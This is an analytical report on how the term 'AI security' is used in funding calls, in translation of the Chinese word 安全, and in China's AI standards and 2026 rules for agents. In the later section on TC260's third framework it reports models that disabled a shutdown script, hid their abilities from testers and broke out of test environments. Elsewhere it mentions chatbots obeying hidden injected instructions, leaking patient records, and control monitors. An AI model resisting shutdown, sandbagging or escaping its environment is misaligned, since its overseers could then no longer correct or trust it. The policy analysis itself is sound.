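Of the funders, the Alignment Project is the least obvious fit for the proposal, because a chatbot that obeys a hidden instruction is doing what the wrong person told it to do, and people don't usually call that misalignment. But the team could build a monitor that checks each action before the chatbot carries it out. The monitor could block the release of a patient's records whether an attacker had asked for them or the chatbot was sending them unprompted. Building it would count as research on control, even though the team started from the same problem.

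The team should not promise any funder a complete solution. According to the National Academies' notes on speakers, Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt attack. A careful proposal would therefore specify which attackers the method should stop and how often it may reject a harmless letter.

The team could offer some version of its work to most of these funders if it made enough changes, mainly to the project's size, the applicant and the system it tests. Misunderstanding "AI security" would matter only if the team read no further than the title of a funding call.

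### How to tell whether the term misdirects money

Uneven funding does not by itself show that the term misdirects money. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a personal view of the field. Chaver finds that work on AI's cyber abilities gets the most mainstream attention and resources, while work on protecting AI from thieves, or computer systems from AI that has escaped control, is neglected. Chaver estimates that about 120 people had made significant progress on five neglected problems, including the protection of model weights, which was equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Chaver counts 150 to 200 contributors to securing critical infrastructure.

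Chaver thinks too few people protect developers, which seems to conflict with Harriet Farlow's complaint that protecting developers crowds out other work. Chaver's estimates come from what he calls a "relatively shallow investigation" and cover people, not grants. Both could be right about the work they think is missing, since Chaver was interested mainly in catastrophic risks and Farlow is concerned with ordinary organisations that use AI.

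The EU's figures are similarly uneven, with about three times as much for AI in cyber defence as for securing AI. But the EU described these topics separately and gave each its own budget, so its officials could see how they were dividing the money, even if they may have divided it badly. A funder with a vague call might arrive at the same division for the same reasons.

Showing that the term "AI security" misdirected money would require a record of what a funder wanted and what it then paid for. A call for proposals records only part of what the funder wanted. Suppose a funder sets aside £5 million to protect AI systems from attack, but advertises it only as "AI security". Two people who don't know which call the projects came from later sort them by subject, and find that £2 million went to AI tools that monitor networks. If the assessors who chose the projects thought the funder wanted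 such tools, the term probably misdirected the £2 million. If the funder had wanted both kinds of work from the start, the awards would be no cause for concern.

The rejected applications matter as well, because assessors who thought security meant stopping spies might have given low marks to good work on poisoned data. A list of winners would not show this. Even a complete set of applications leaves out researchers who read the title and never applied, so somebody would have to survey them.

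A funder could test whether the term "AI security" affects how proposals are assessed by giving two groups of assessors the same proposals, with calls that differ only in whether they use the term or describe the work in full. If both groups ranked the proposals in much the same order, that would suggest the term has little effect on assessment, although it might still affect who applies.

AISI's records could help. It selected 20 projects for its earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, and later awarded money through the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Comparing the first two would not isolate the effect of replacing "safety" with "security", because their aims also differed. The Alignment Project would be a useful comparison because its scope is explicit. If some of its 60 awards also went to work outside that scope, a few projects outside the Challenge Fund's scope would be weak evidence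 against the term "AI security".

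## Languages with one word for safety and security

Chinese has one common word, 安全, for both safety and security, so a word-for-word translation would render both halves of the title *AI Safety vs. AI Security* as 人工智能安全. Clear English descriptions help people who apply for grants in English, but an agreement with China also has to work in Chinese. Lin and colleagues would need new Chinese terms or long explanations before an official in Beijing could use their definitions.

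German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, and engineers who need to be exact add another word, as in *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security). French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but industries use them differently. In French aviation, *sécurité* is about accidents and *sûreté* is about hijackers and bombs. In nuclear power, *sûreté* is about accidents, while *sécurité* is broader and also covers sabotage. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) claims that English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, which seems exaggerated.

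France's member of the international network of institutes is INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. *Sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", so France could have followed Britain's 2025 change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" without altering the French name.

### Translating 安全

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that its meaning depends on context. Applied to AI, it can refer to extreme dangers, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security" for politically sensitive subjects. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

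Chinese uses 安全 for both safety and security, and the word before it usually shows which is meant, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). Chinese can also make the distinction explicit, as nuclear specialists do with 核安全 for safety and 核安保 for security. 人工智能安全 (AI safety or AI security) is unclear in the same way as "AI security" in English, because "AI" doesn't show what needs protection or from whom.

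Translators working from these languages have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a voluntary catalogue of AI risks in September 2024 and called it the AI Safety Governance Framework in English. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) used "safety" in the headline and "Security" in the text. A year later, CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) used "security" for the second version. Only the version number had changed in the Chinese title, but someone who saw only the English titles might think that China had moved from safety to security, as Britain appeared to do in 2025.

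Official English also varies between "safety" and "security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* opens with the aims of preventing "AI safety risks" and putting equal emphasis on "development and security". In July 2025, Chinese research bodies published a bilingual set of commitments for AI companies. The single 安全 in the Chinese title became "Security and Safety" in English, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a news article that includes the full text.

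Sometimes a reader can work out the meaning from the surrounding text. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI, in the official translation. The clause appeared in a section on national security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, while AI-generated content came up elsewhere. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, but couldn't tell which ones. The Chinese text was just as vague as the translation, so a better English definition would not have helped.

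### The standards of 2025

China's standards for generative AI are much more specific. The national standards body released final versions of three of them on 25 April 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. All three took effect that November.

The main standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. Companies must guard against all 31 when they filter training data, fine-tune a model, monitor users' prompts and filter the answers. Another of the standards requires them to fine-tune on at least 200 examples per risk.

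Companies also have to test their models. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, reports that each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions must cover every kind of content and every language the service supports, and the company must update them at least once a month.

The standards are officially recommendations. But before a company can legally launch a model, it has to register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit its test questions and keyword lists. Concordia AI therefore treats the standards as compulsory in practice.

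The risks at the top of the list include undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and endangering national security. Many governments would object to the same things, at least as worded here. Colville shows how broadly these terms can apply, using sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. In these samples, advocating human rights can threaten state power, academic research or public art can count as terrorism, and Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity.

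Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve traditional cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's work. The test was small, and Colville ran it before the standards took effect, so the standards can't fully explain the results. But an earlier technical document, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, already included guidelines on questions about China's political system and history.

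### Protecting the political order

A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan doesn't fit well under any of the three English meanings of "AI security". Nobody has attacked the model or used it to break into a network. National security comes closest, but discussions of it in English are usually about rival states and armed groups. Here the threat is a citizen's question and the model's frank answer, and the thing being protected is the Communist Party's hold on power. If an English-speaking official classifies this as national security, the term covers both protecting the power grid from a foreign army and stopping a student from reading about Taiwan's elections.

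Political aims can also affect a category that looks purely technical. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the entry on injection attacks describes an attacker who bypasses a model's guardrails to make it produce illegal information. An engineer outside China would recognise this as prompt injection and class the defence as securing AI. But Chinese law determines what is illegal, and that includes some criticism of the government, so the engineer could help build a better filter without knowing what it would block.

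The official English word can mislead in other ways. TC260's third framework lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a risk. The English contents page translates the heading for this entry as "Inherent safety risks of AI". An American trade official would probably not call an export ban a safety risk, though it plainly matters to China's national security.

Combined test scores have the same problem. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that do work like AISI's, describes FlagEval, a platform for comparing models. FlagEval's "Safety and values" category covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks or discloses private information, and also whether it "maliciously slanders" the Party. Suppose a Brazilian hospital is choosing between two chatbots that score 90% and 80% on a test like this. The one that scored 80% may be better at keeping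 patients' records private and have lost marks only for its political answers. The hospital needs the separate results, whatever the total is called.

### Carnegie's findings and Colville's warning

Colville's account of the standards is part of a disagreement with researchers at Carnegie. In 2024 Sheehan saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials were taking extreme risks from AI seriously. For example, Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, had signed a paper that warned of human extinction.

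A year later, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found stronger evidence in the second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025. TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed excluding sensitive material from training data. It also warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. To prevent loss of control, it proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

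Sheehan and Singer think the second version of the framework was written mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though a United Nations meeting was only a week away. The first version had also led to Chinese standards, including rules on labelling AI-generated content. This makes the second version better evidence of what Chinese regulators may do next than a document written to impress foreigners would be.

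In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI 安全 that included testing their models. Singer saw in it a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. Colville calls this an "imagined convergence", because 10 of the 17 companies also contributed to the generative AI standards and so knew that Chinese regulators used "red-teaming", which the companies promised to do, for a process that included political questions.

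The objection to relying on the pledge's vocabulary is fair, but it doesn't show that the companies were thinking only of politics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they also promised to strengthen the security of their software and hardware and to research the safety of frontier AI.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) itself reported that the first framework considered the possibility of AI seizing control from humans. A government can worry about both politically sensitive output and losing control of a model. Sheehan and Singer connect the two worries, since an AI that escaped human control would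 also have escaped the Party's control.

They differ over how much to infer from non-binding documents. The history of the 2025 standards supports Colville's caution. An early preparatory document mentioned deception, self-replication, and models that could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI reports that both the draft national standard and the final version left this passage out. The rules that companies have to follow therefore cover political content but not these frontier risks.

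That evidence is limited because the drafts came out in the spring of 2024, before TC260 had published either of its first two frameworks. Standards written afterwards are a fairer test of Carnegie's view. TC260's plans from January 2025 included standards on loss of control. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority, since it was unlikely to happen soon.

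### Rules for agents in 2026

In 2026, Chinese regulators paid more attention to what AI systems do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines for AI agents that the internet regulator and other bodies issued in May. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users are supposed to keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside poisoned data.

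In July the national standards body approved a plan for a compulsory standard on basic 安全 requirements for agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest by a Chinese research centre for the security of industrial control systems. This standard would be formally compulsory, while the 2025 standards are compulsory only in practice.

TC260's third framework came out in September. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

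These developments support Carnegie's view more strongly than the pledge did, but the content of the compulsory standard will be better evidence. If it requires companies to show that an agent stops when told to, concern about loss of control will have led to a binding rule. If it mostly lists forbidden outputs, Colville's caution will look justified. It could easily do both, in which case the number and difficulty of the tests for each would matter more than the standard's title.

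People can agree about a danger and still disagree about policy. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. But China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and Amodei had also argued for export controls and for keeping democracies as far ahead as possible. Chinese officials could dislike that proposal even if they understood what he meant by "safety".

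### Agreements that name the danger

Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a unified framework for AI risks is neither achievable nor necessary. Narrower agreements may not need one. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists met in London and signed a statement about AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited skills might master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. A translator can put this warning into Chinese or English without deciding whether it is about safety or security.

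Governments now have a practical reason to be equally specific. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the official American term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. If the two governments agree to report any agent that attacks computers outside its test environment, officials on both sides can recognise such an event. If they agree to report "serious safety and security incidents", the Chinese text may use the single word 安全 for both safety and security, and an official in Beijing could reasonably use the channel to complain about an American chatbot that criticises the Party.
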